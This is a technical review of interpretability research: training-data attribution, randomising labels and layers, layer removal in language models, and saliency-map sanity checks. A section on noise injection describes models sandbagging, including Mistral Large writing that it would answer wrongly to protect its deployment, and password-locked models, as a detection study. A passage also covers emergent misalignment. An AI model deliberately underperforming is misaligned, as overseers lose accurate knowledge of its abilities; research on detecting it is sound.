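Influence scores are simple to compare with a text's content when the output is a fact, because we can check whether the text states that fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar, which compresses each gradient by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar was worse at finding texts that state a fact than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that uses no information about the model. Chang and colleagues argued that the texts that most influence a factual answer need not state the fact.

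Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, Sindlinger and colleagues report that a document supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues emphasised documents that demonstrate a procedure, such as a way of solving similar problems, rather than documents that contain the answer. If models learn to reason from such documents, checking whether the most influential texts contain the answer is the wrong test for reasoning questions.

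When high-scoring texts don't state a fact, the scores may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact indirectly, for instance from texts that mention Warsaw and Poland together without calling Warsaw the capital. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by controlling the training data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the data and another only on the sentences without that property. If only the first model preferred correct test sentences to incorrect ones, the removed sentences had taught it the property, and an accurate attribution method should give those sentences high scores.

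They did this for four grammatical constructions and for facts from a collection of 7,731, using models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One ranking used the influence on the correct sentence. Another used the difference between the influence on the correct sentence and on an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Taking the difference should cancel out what the two sentences share. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain product of gradients, each on a sample of about 5 million training sentences.

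The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. How often they had it, and how the others were relevant, depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. This is good evidence that scores are linked to content, and the control makes it better evidence than a reader's impression. It doesn't test the individual ranking, because Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without all the sentences that had the property, not without the ones that scored highest. The facts were also difficult for such small models. One trained on 5.6 billion tokens got only 3.6% of the factual questions right, so the researchers trained another on Wikipedia.

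Other methods sometimes beat keyword search. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared ways of finding the 66 toxic examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. It measured average precision, which is 1 if all the toxic examples are ranked first and around 0.007 for a random order. The keyword search BM25 scored 0.292, a comparison of the model's activations 0.404, and a plain product of gradients 0.631. DataInf, which adds an approximation of the inverse Hessian that takes little compute, scored only 0.152, so a poor approximation can be worse than none. The product of gradients also beat BM25 at finding texts that expressed a given fact. Its top 50 results included 49% of them, compared with 35% for BM25.

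### Whether the methods agree

Methods that measure the same influence should rank the training data in roughly the same order. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate text model, or shared words.

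Methods in the same family agreed moderately on rankings. Agreement between families was low and varied with the task, but was similar across models. A high score from one method is therefore weak evidence of a high score from another, and calling a text "influential" means little without naming the method.

Methods from different families disagree on the complete ranking of examples, yet earlier studies had found that they often did about equally well in practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods agree on which of two examples matters more. They tested this by using the difference between one method's scores for two texts to predict which text another method would rank higher.

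The distinction seems smaller than presented. A prediction from a single difference amounts to little more than counting the pairs that both methods put in the same order. Kendall's τ, one of the measures used to compare complete rankings, is that count rescaled. If two methods agree on 65% of pairs, τ is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, which sounds much lower but describes the same agreement. A simpler explanation would be that many practical tasks require only a rough ranking.

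### Whether changing the texts changes the model

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper gives three reasons. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate for such large models, and fine-tuning may not have converged. More fundamentally, a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behaviour. Better approximations could fix the first problem but not the last.

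One check that takes little compute is the tail-patch test, used by Chang and colleagues, which trains the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring texts and measures how much the probability of the output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on novels and other books from Project Gutenberg. The paper's own method, DABGO, trains the model for ten steps to make the output more likely and, separately, for ten steps to make it less likely. It then ranks the training texts by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models.

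The table shows the average change in the output's probability, up or down, as a percentage of its original value. Gecko ranks texts by how similar they are in meaning to the output.

| Method | Wikipedia, top text | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top text | Books, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 215.8% |
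| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

TrackStar did hardly better than random choice on Wikipedia, but Berdoz and colleagues left out the part that adapts the curvature estimate to the query. BM25's high score for a single text shows a weakness of the test, which favours texts that resemble the output. If a text contains almost the same sentence as the output, training on it again will raise the probability of that sentence, even if the model would have produced it without ever seeing the text.

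Retraining the model without the text avoids this problem. Berdoz and colleagues tested four outputs of the model trained on books this way, removing 20, 50 or 100 texts each time. Removing the texts chosen by DABGO raised the loss on the outputs more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar, but four outputs are too few to establish a general ranking.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger retraining experiment in linguistics to study how models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that don't directly show it. They trained five small models, each with 67 million weights, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They tested 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself".

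A model either prefers the right sentence or it doesn't, and a yes-or-no result has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues therefore took the margin m, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and used the loss

log(1 + exp(−m)).

The slope of this loss is about −0.27 at a margin of 1 and about −0.007 at a margin of 5. Pairs that the model barely gets right therefore count about 40 times as much as pairs it gets right easily, so sentences that could change an uncertain preference tend to score higher.

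For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank all the training sentences and removed those that showed the phenomenon directly. They called the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, indirect evidence. Then they retrained each model from scratch without these sentences, keeping the same initial weights and data order, and tested it on pairs they had not used for the ranking. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

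Removing the high-scoring sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. This extra loss was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 and, for the five phenomena with enough direct examples, the loss from removing 60,000 of those. The loss was mostly specific to the intended phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's evidence.

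This is strong evidence that high-scoring text can change a model, and resemblance in wording doesn't explain it. Resemblance in structure may explain part of it, because the high-scoring sentences met some or all of a phenomenon's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random ones (median across phenomena). However, the result applies to large groups of sentences, so we can't infer from it whether any one sentence has the effect its score predicts. The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena the models had not learned well in the first place.

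Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got a different result when they fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They calculated which fine-tuning examples should strengthen or weaken abstention, using 300 unanswerable questions, and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then changed the selected examples in three ways:

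- **Deleting** them, which should weaken abstention if the examples support it and strengthen it if they oppose it.
- **Upweighting** them, by counting each example twice, which should do the reverse.
- **Rewriting** the response while keeping the question, so that it either declines to answer or gives an answer.

Deleting and upweighting training examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, even though influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Using other weights did not help. Rewriting the same examples shifted abstention in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did.

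Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when they don't predict the effect of removing the original text. That seems right, but it changes what the score means, because rewriting a response adds a lesson that was not in the data. The effect of the rewrite therefore can't show that the original response caused the model's behaviour. One of their "helpful" examples asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. A new response to that question would plausibly affect how a model handles other unanswerable questions, whatever the old response had taught it.

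The contrast with the grammar study may come from the stage of training. A model trained from scratch on Wikipedia can learn grammatical rules only from that data, whereas a model that enters fine-tuning may already have learned when to decline from its pretraining data. Neither experiment tests this explanation. The experiments also differed in their scoring targets and the behaviours they studied, so we can't say which difference matters most.

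### Scoring data against an internal direction

Influence functions usually explain a specific output. If an engineer uses one malicious reply to investigate why a model has become malicious, the influence scores may favour training examples that happen to share the reply's phrases. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring the training data against a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour. The direction can come from a simple classifier trained on activations or from a sparse autoencoder.

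If v is the direction and a(x) is the list of activations in one layer for an input x, the strength of the concept is v · a(x), the sum of the products of matching entries. Concept Influence uses the ordinary influence formula but replaces the gradient of the loss on the output with the gradient of this strength. For example, it estimates which training examples make the model represent "evil" more strongly, rather than which ones make a particular evil sentence more likely.

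This takes as long as an ordinary influence calculation. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores by leaving out the Hessian and then the gradients with respect to the weights. Projection difference compares the activations for the response in the training data with those for the response that the model would write itself:

score = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)].

The vector filter leaves out the model's own response and uses only v · a(training response).

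Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). In one training example, the training response has activations (2, 1) and the model's own response has (1.5, 1). Their strengths are 2.0 and 1.7, so the projection difference is 0.3. In a second example, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which give strengths of 1.4 and −0.6 and a projection difference of 2.0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher because its training response is more evil, but projection difference ranks it lower because the model already writes similar responses and has little to learn from it.

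Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They built four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. After ranking the examples with each method, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again without the highest-scoring ones. Another AI model then rated its answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

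Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the ratings, and training only on the most influential ones increased them. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the scores that take less compute did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many cases. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Llama3.1-8B, and for flattery instead of evil.

This test changes the data and retrains the model, so it supports a claim about the data's effects as well as about scores. It is easier than most real cases, though, because half of the examples were bad by design, and any method that recognises bad examples would do fairly well. The vector filter does little more than that. It measures how closely an example's activations match the concept, but does not estimate what training on the example would do. Its success suggests that much of the useful information in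 these datasets came from the examples' resemblance to the concept, measured in the model's activations rather than in the wording.

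## Randomising labels, layers and weights to see what a network depends on

Researchers studying influence removed training data to find out what a model had depended on. Randomisation is a blunter way to find out. Researchers have randomised the training labels, single layers or all the weights at once. These experiments were meant to study the networks themselves, though randomised networks can also be used to check interpretability tools.

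### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label chosen at random from the dataset's ten classes. Each image kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. They used the same training settings as for the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
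|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, so training accuracy hardly distinguishes a network that has learned to recognise cats from one that has memorised noise.

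Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. On the much larger ImageNet, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any change to its settings. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and they started to do so sooner than with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give each its own label.

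The result rules out a popular explanation of why networks do well on new images. According to this explanation, a given type of network can only represent fairly simple rules, so a rule that fits 50,000 training images is unlikely to fit them by luck. Rademacher complexity turns the idea into a number. We give each of n examples a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h that matches these labels best, and average over many random draws:

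complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ · h(xᵢ) ].

Suppose we have two examples and the only available models are "always +1" and "always −1". If the two random labels agree, one of the models matches both and the score is 1. If they differ, each model gets one right and one wrong, so the score is 0. The complexity is the average score, 0.5. A family of models that can produce any labels has a complexity of 1. A low complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test accuracy, but a complexity of 1 puts no useful limit on that gap.

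Training on random labels comes close to measuring this quantity directly, and gives a value of about 1. The gap between the small Inception network's training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Since the network was the same both times, its complexity can't explain the difference. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, can't explain it either, because its definition doesn't depend on the labels.

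Another possible explanation for why networks generalise was regularisation, techniques that discourage memorising, such as weight decay or randomly cropping the images. Using both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised without them. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorising. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly with it, although AlexNet no longer converged.

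Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough. The networks in the table have over ten times as many.

These results don't show that networks memorise photographs with true labels in the same way. When only some labels were random, test error rose steadily with their share, so the networks must have learned the remaining pattern while memorising the random labels. The training procedure may favour simple solutions when they exist. For linear models, gradient descent ends at a solution with small weights, but Zhang and colleagues concede that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes as a puzzle why a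 learning algorithm without a simple class of models generalises well.

A network can still learn something from randomly labelled images, because the images themselves have structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained VGG16 networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned them on different images from the same set. Training on random labels first sometimes helped the networks learn the real labels. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

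### Resetting one layer at a time

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) looked for differences between layers using a four-step procedure that undoes training in one layer.

1. Train a network as usual and keep a copy of its initial weights.
2. Choose one layer and replace its weights, either with their initial values (re-initialisation) or with a fresh random draw (re-randomisation).
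3. Leave every other layer as it is, without further training.
4. Measure the test accuracy, restore the layer and move on to the next.

Both resets erase what training put into the layer, but re-initialisation disrupts the network less. Suppose a weight starts at 0.9 and training moves it to 1. Re-initialisation returns it to 0.9, which makes its contribution 10% smaller, while re-randomisation might give −0.4 and reverse its contribution. The other layers were also trained alongside the layer's original starting weights and may depend on them. If the network still works after a layer is re-initialised but not after it is re-randomised, it depends on that layer's particular random starting weights and hardly at all on what the layer learned.

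The layers fell into two groups. Resetting a "robust" layer to its initial values did little harm, while resetting a "critical" one brought the network close to random guessing. In sufficiently wide fully connected networks trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical, and resetting any single later layer did little harm. A layer's robustness was not obviously related to how far its weights had moved during training.

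In ResNets, which consist of several stages of blocks, the robust blocks were generally those after the first in each stage. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), the first version of the work, tested two small ResNets on CIFAR-10 by running randomly chosen blocks, at most one per stage, with random weights.

| Blocks with random weights | Accuracy, 2 stages of 4 blocks | Accuracy, 4 stages of 4 blocks |
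|---|---|---|
| None | 91.05% | 90.08% |
| One | 89.45% | 89.64% |
| Two | 87.70% | 89.13% |
| Four | – | 88.24% |

The larger network lost less than two points even with a quarter of its blocks randomised. This is partly because a residual block adds its result to its input, giving x + F(x), so x still reaches the next block if F becomes random. A layer without this shortcut would pass on only the random result.

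A layer that can be reset to its initial values with little loss of accuracy isn't necessarily useless. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, each layer after the first could be reset alone, but resetting all of them together badly hurt accuracy. Resetting every other layer did much less harm, so about half of the layers could be reset at once. Deeper ResNets showed the same pattern. Two layers may do overlapping work, so that the network can lose either but not both.

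Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained most of these networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. This made the networks less accurate. For example, a ResNet50 had an error rate of 34.8% on ImageNet without either technique and 25.0% with both. The division into robust and critical layers was still pronounced in networks trained with both.

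They conclude that counting weights is too coarse a way to study generalisation, which agrees with the results on random labels. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) turned the effect into a measure of complexity based on the shape of the valley in the loss between a module's initial and final weights. They report that this measure explains why some architectures generalise better than others, which earlier measures failed to do.

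### Unfamiliar activations

Resetting a critical layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers never trained on such activations. The ability that disappears may therefore not be contained in the layer we reset.

A two-layer network shows the problem. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it should answer "yes" when x is positive. The first layer adds 5 and the second subtracts 5, so the output is x, and the network answers "yes" if the output is above zero. Suppose the first layer's constant was initially 0. If we reset it to that value, the second layer receives x instead of x + 5 and produces a number between −6 and −4. The network then always answers "no" and is right only half the time. The first layer therefore counts as critical under the test, even though it did nothing useful and its reset version passes on all the information the second layer needs. Changing the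 second layer's constant to 0 would repair the network.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that, for many layers in some ResNet50s, restoring the weights from an early checkpoint did more damage than restoring the initial weights. If damage measured lost learning, the checkpoint should have done less, because it already had some training. They suggest that the weights moved a lot early in training and later returned to a more robust state. The distances between the weights supported this on CIFAR-10, but the link was not clear on ImageNet.

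One way to reduce the confound is to train the rest of the network around layers that stay frozen at random values. Using this kind of comparison, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that CIFAR-10 networks could do about as well without those layers. On ImageNet, networks without them did significantly worse, so even random layers were useful there.

The problem also arises when researchers remove something smaller than a layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measures how accurately a simple classifier (a probe) can extract a fact from a layer's activations in a language model, and how much performance falls when the direction the probe uses is removed. In every pretrained model it tested, the two measurements peaked at different layers. For Pythia-410M on a task with nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 22 (98.8%), but removing the direction reduced performance most at layer 9. The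 paper argues that the fall in performance shows how much the removal disturbs the format of a layer's activations, and does not establish that the network depends on that direction.

### Removing layers from language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found a similar unevenness in language models, which also pass information around each layer through shortcuts. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed layers of LLaMA-2-7B one at a time and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). Removing a layer raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested, and by only 0.22 for layer 12.

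Which layers can be removed depends on the model and on the test used to measure the damage. The best single layer to remove was in the middle of LLaMA-2-7B, while the most removable layers in Mistral were near the end. When two methods each chose eight layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B, they chose entirely different ones. One method favoured late layers and seemed to better preserve performance on specific tasks, while the other favoured middle layers and seemed to better preserve general language modelling.

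The contrast was much sharper in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. According to *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), disabling layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, while disabling layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. The paper classes ten layers as "redundant" and eight as "critical", although its table labels at least nine as critical. It also calls layer 11 the "model brain" and layers 8 to 11 the core of the model's reasoning. Perplexity figures can't justify these names, because disabling a layer could also raise perplexity enormously by giving later layers unfamiliar activations, wherever the model's reasoning takes place.

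Two other experiments perturbed layers without removing them entirely. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) found that early layers were more sensitive than later ones in DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to find names in text, as they were in the fully connected image networks. *PragWorld* (2025) tested how well models keep track of a conversation. For each layer of Phi-3.5, the researchers zeroed the output of the part that processes each token separately. Accuracy fell when they did this at layers 2, 9 and 16, but rose at seven other layers, which they infer contain misleading shortcuts.

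So the broad pattern holds for language models. They depend heavily on some layers, but many of the others can be removed one at a time with little effect. The positions of the critical layers differ between models.

### Adding noise to every weight

Adding noise to all of a model's weights at once may reveal an ability the model is hiding, though it can't show where in the network that ability is located. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a question it can answer has to work out the answer, or at least recognise it, and then avoid giving it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that a little noise might disrupt the avoidance while leaving much of the ability intact, so the score would rise. In a model that isn't sandbagging, noise should almost never improve the score by much.

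They added a separate random number to every weight,

w ← w + ε,

where ε comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, ran the test at each level, and repeated this with five random seeds. For some experiments they added the noise through small add-on matrices, which was faster. The improvement ratio is

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m the highest score at any noise level. If a model's score goes from 20% to 50%, the ratio is 2.5.

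The models underperformed for three reasons. Some had instructions to answer incorrectly. Others were "password-locked", meaning that fine-tuning had taught them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was told to do its best on a set of maths problems, but then read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. In the ordinary condition, the note warned it against doing badly instead.

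| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | φ, ordinary | φ, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU (many subjects) | Instruction | 1.055 | 1.450 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K (maths problems) | Instruction | 1.000 | 1.857 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 (school science) | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Instruction | 1.047 | 2.039 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | Password | 1.000 | 5.000 |
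| Mistral Large | GSM8K, 30 problems | Developer's note | 1.075 | 1.515 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio for every combination of model and test, including those not shown here. A small decision tree using only this ratio distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 96.2% on models left out of its training data.

On multiple-choice tests, a model's score can rise by a large ratio without the model recovering any ability. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, but a model that avoids correct answers can score far less. If it starts at 5%, noise that reduces it to random guessing will raise its score fivefold. Phi-3-medium must have started below 10%, because its score rose by a ratio of 10.286 and couldn't exceed 100%. Such a rise is still a sign that something was holding the score down, but a score well below chance is suspicious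 even without added noise.

GSM8K is a better test because a random number is almost never the right answer. The most convincing result came from Mistral Large, which solved 66.6% of the 30 problems without noise, while two noisy versions solved all of them. The model without noise sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Those two noisy versions didn't mention the note's incentives.

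The comparison with ordinary models is less strict because a low starting score leaves more room for a high ratio. A model that starts at 20% could reach a ratio of 5, while one that starts at 90% can't exceed 1.11. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model at full performance. A stricter control would be a model that scores just as badly because it can't do better. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 scores, so chance inflates it, particularly on a short test. PragWorld's result for Phi-3.5 shows that damage can improve the score of a model nobody told to underperform, so the size of an improvement matters more than whether one occurs.

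*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a modified form of noise to reproduce the original effect on models instructed to underperform, then applied the method to fine-tuned models. Tice and colleagues had only one example of a model that underperformed without instructions or special training, and did not know whether the method would work on sandbagging that arose during ordinary training. They also expected a weaker effect on harder tasks such as software engineering, where the noise may destroy the skill being tested as easily as the sandbagging.

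## Using a randomised network to check saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a network's output. An engineer might use one to check whether a network that reads X-rays relies on the bone or on a hospital's tag in the corner. Researchers had often preferred the methods whose maps looked most convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test of the maps themselves. They randomised a network to destroy what it had learned, then checked whether its maps changed.

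### How the methods compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the image x,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The saliency map here consists of the same slopes, one per pixel, that feature visualisation uses to change the image. If a network computes S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the program computes the slopes. To find a gradient, a program works back through the layers from the output. At a unit that replaces negative totals with zero, it passes the slope back only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative slopes at these units.

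Suppose a network has two units, max(0, x + y) and max(0, x − y), and its score is twice the first minus three times the second. For the input (2, 1), both units are active, so the score is −x + 5y = 3 and the gradient map is (−1, 5). Guided Backpropagation discards the slope of −3 at the second unit and gives (2, 2). This map does not show that raising x lowers the score. It would stay at (2, 2) if we replaced the −3 with any other negative weight, while the gradient map would change.

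Grad-CAM works on the channels of the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, it averages the slope of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ. It then combines the channels' activations Aₖ:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ).

For example, suppose one channel has activations 4, 0 and 1 at three positions and a weight of 0.5, and another has activations 0, 2 and 2 and a weight of −1. The weighted sums are 2, −2 and −1.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives a map of 2, 0 and 0. Such maps are coarse, so Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying them by the Guided Backpropagation map.

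Three other methods start from the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes over a series of images running from a baseline, typically all zeros, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

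An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. A map that explains what a network learned should change when its learned weights are replaced with random ones. An edge detector's output stays the same because it doesn't depend on the network.

The first test replaced trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the saliency map for the same image. One version started at the output layer and randomised more of the network at each step, until no trained weights remained. Another randomised only one layer. The test used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

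In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a scan as a network trained on the real diagnoses, the map couldn't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. One such measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when ranked by score. Suppose four pixels score (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) before randomisation and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2) after it. Every score has changed but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1 and, by this measure, removing everything the network learned has not affected the map.

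Some methods also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. If the maps are (0.9, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and (−0.8, −0.5, 0.4, 0.2), the rank correlation is −0.2 with the signs and 1 without them. Adebayo and colleagues calculated both. They also used SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of their edges. As a control, they compared maps from three of the methods with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

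### Which methods passed

| Method | Effect of randomisation on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Large change in both tests | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Visible change in both tests | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none for weights; with random labels, still marked most of a digit | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none for weights | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained | Depends on the measure |

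Guided Backpropagation clearly failed the randomisation check on a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands. Its maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

For the methods in the last row, the outline comes from the image itself. A black background pixel has the value 0, so multiplying it by any slope gives 0, and multiplying a digit's pixels by random numbers still leaves a digit-shaped pattern. An untrained network's design can also produce edges. In a one-layer convolutional network, the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern of active units is the same in all uniform areas but different at edges.

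Grad-CAM's pass was less clear than it appears in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out that some methods produced maps that looked very similar but were scored as different. The result therefore depends partly on how researchers compare the maps.

### Whether the task decides the result

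Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail the randomisation check. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The two maps would then be similar even though the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, because many show one object near the centre.

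In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the network learns and which images researchers use for the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps across several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

effect = Σₜ P(t | x) · [ map(x; trained on t) − map(x; random) ].

Researchers designed tasks in which a correct saliency map should look different from a random network's map. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network had to name the digit and another the shape. A third task placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

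Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. For the pair of photographs, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for an untrained network and for one trained on a different task highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation. They accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

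These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely independent of the network. But on age estimation, an ordinary task, its maps were almost identical for a trained and a random network, so a user could not have told from them whether the network had learned anything. The comparisons also rely on a few example maps that readers judge by eye.

### What randomising from the output leaves intact

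Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between randomisation tests and tests that hide parts of an image. They used blurred patches to cover the regions that each saliency map scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured how far the class score fell. A better map should produce a larger fall. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although they do worse under randomisation.

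One explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. Part of SSIM is the fraction

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the fraction is tiny. A program that printed random numbers without using the network at all would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good result may come from this. Binder and colleagues show that the problem affects several other measures too.

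The other explanation is that randomising a network from the output downwards preserves much of its behaviour, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They give three reasons for this.

- If the untouched early layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing after them can respond to it either. When they randomised the layers of a VGG-16 network above layer 12, LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and a person's facial features, and still gave little weight to a lake or grass.
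- Shortcuts carry activations around a randomised layer. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, and the maps barely changed.
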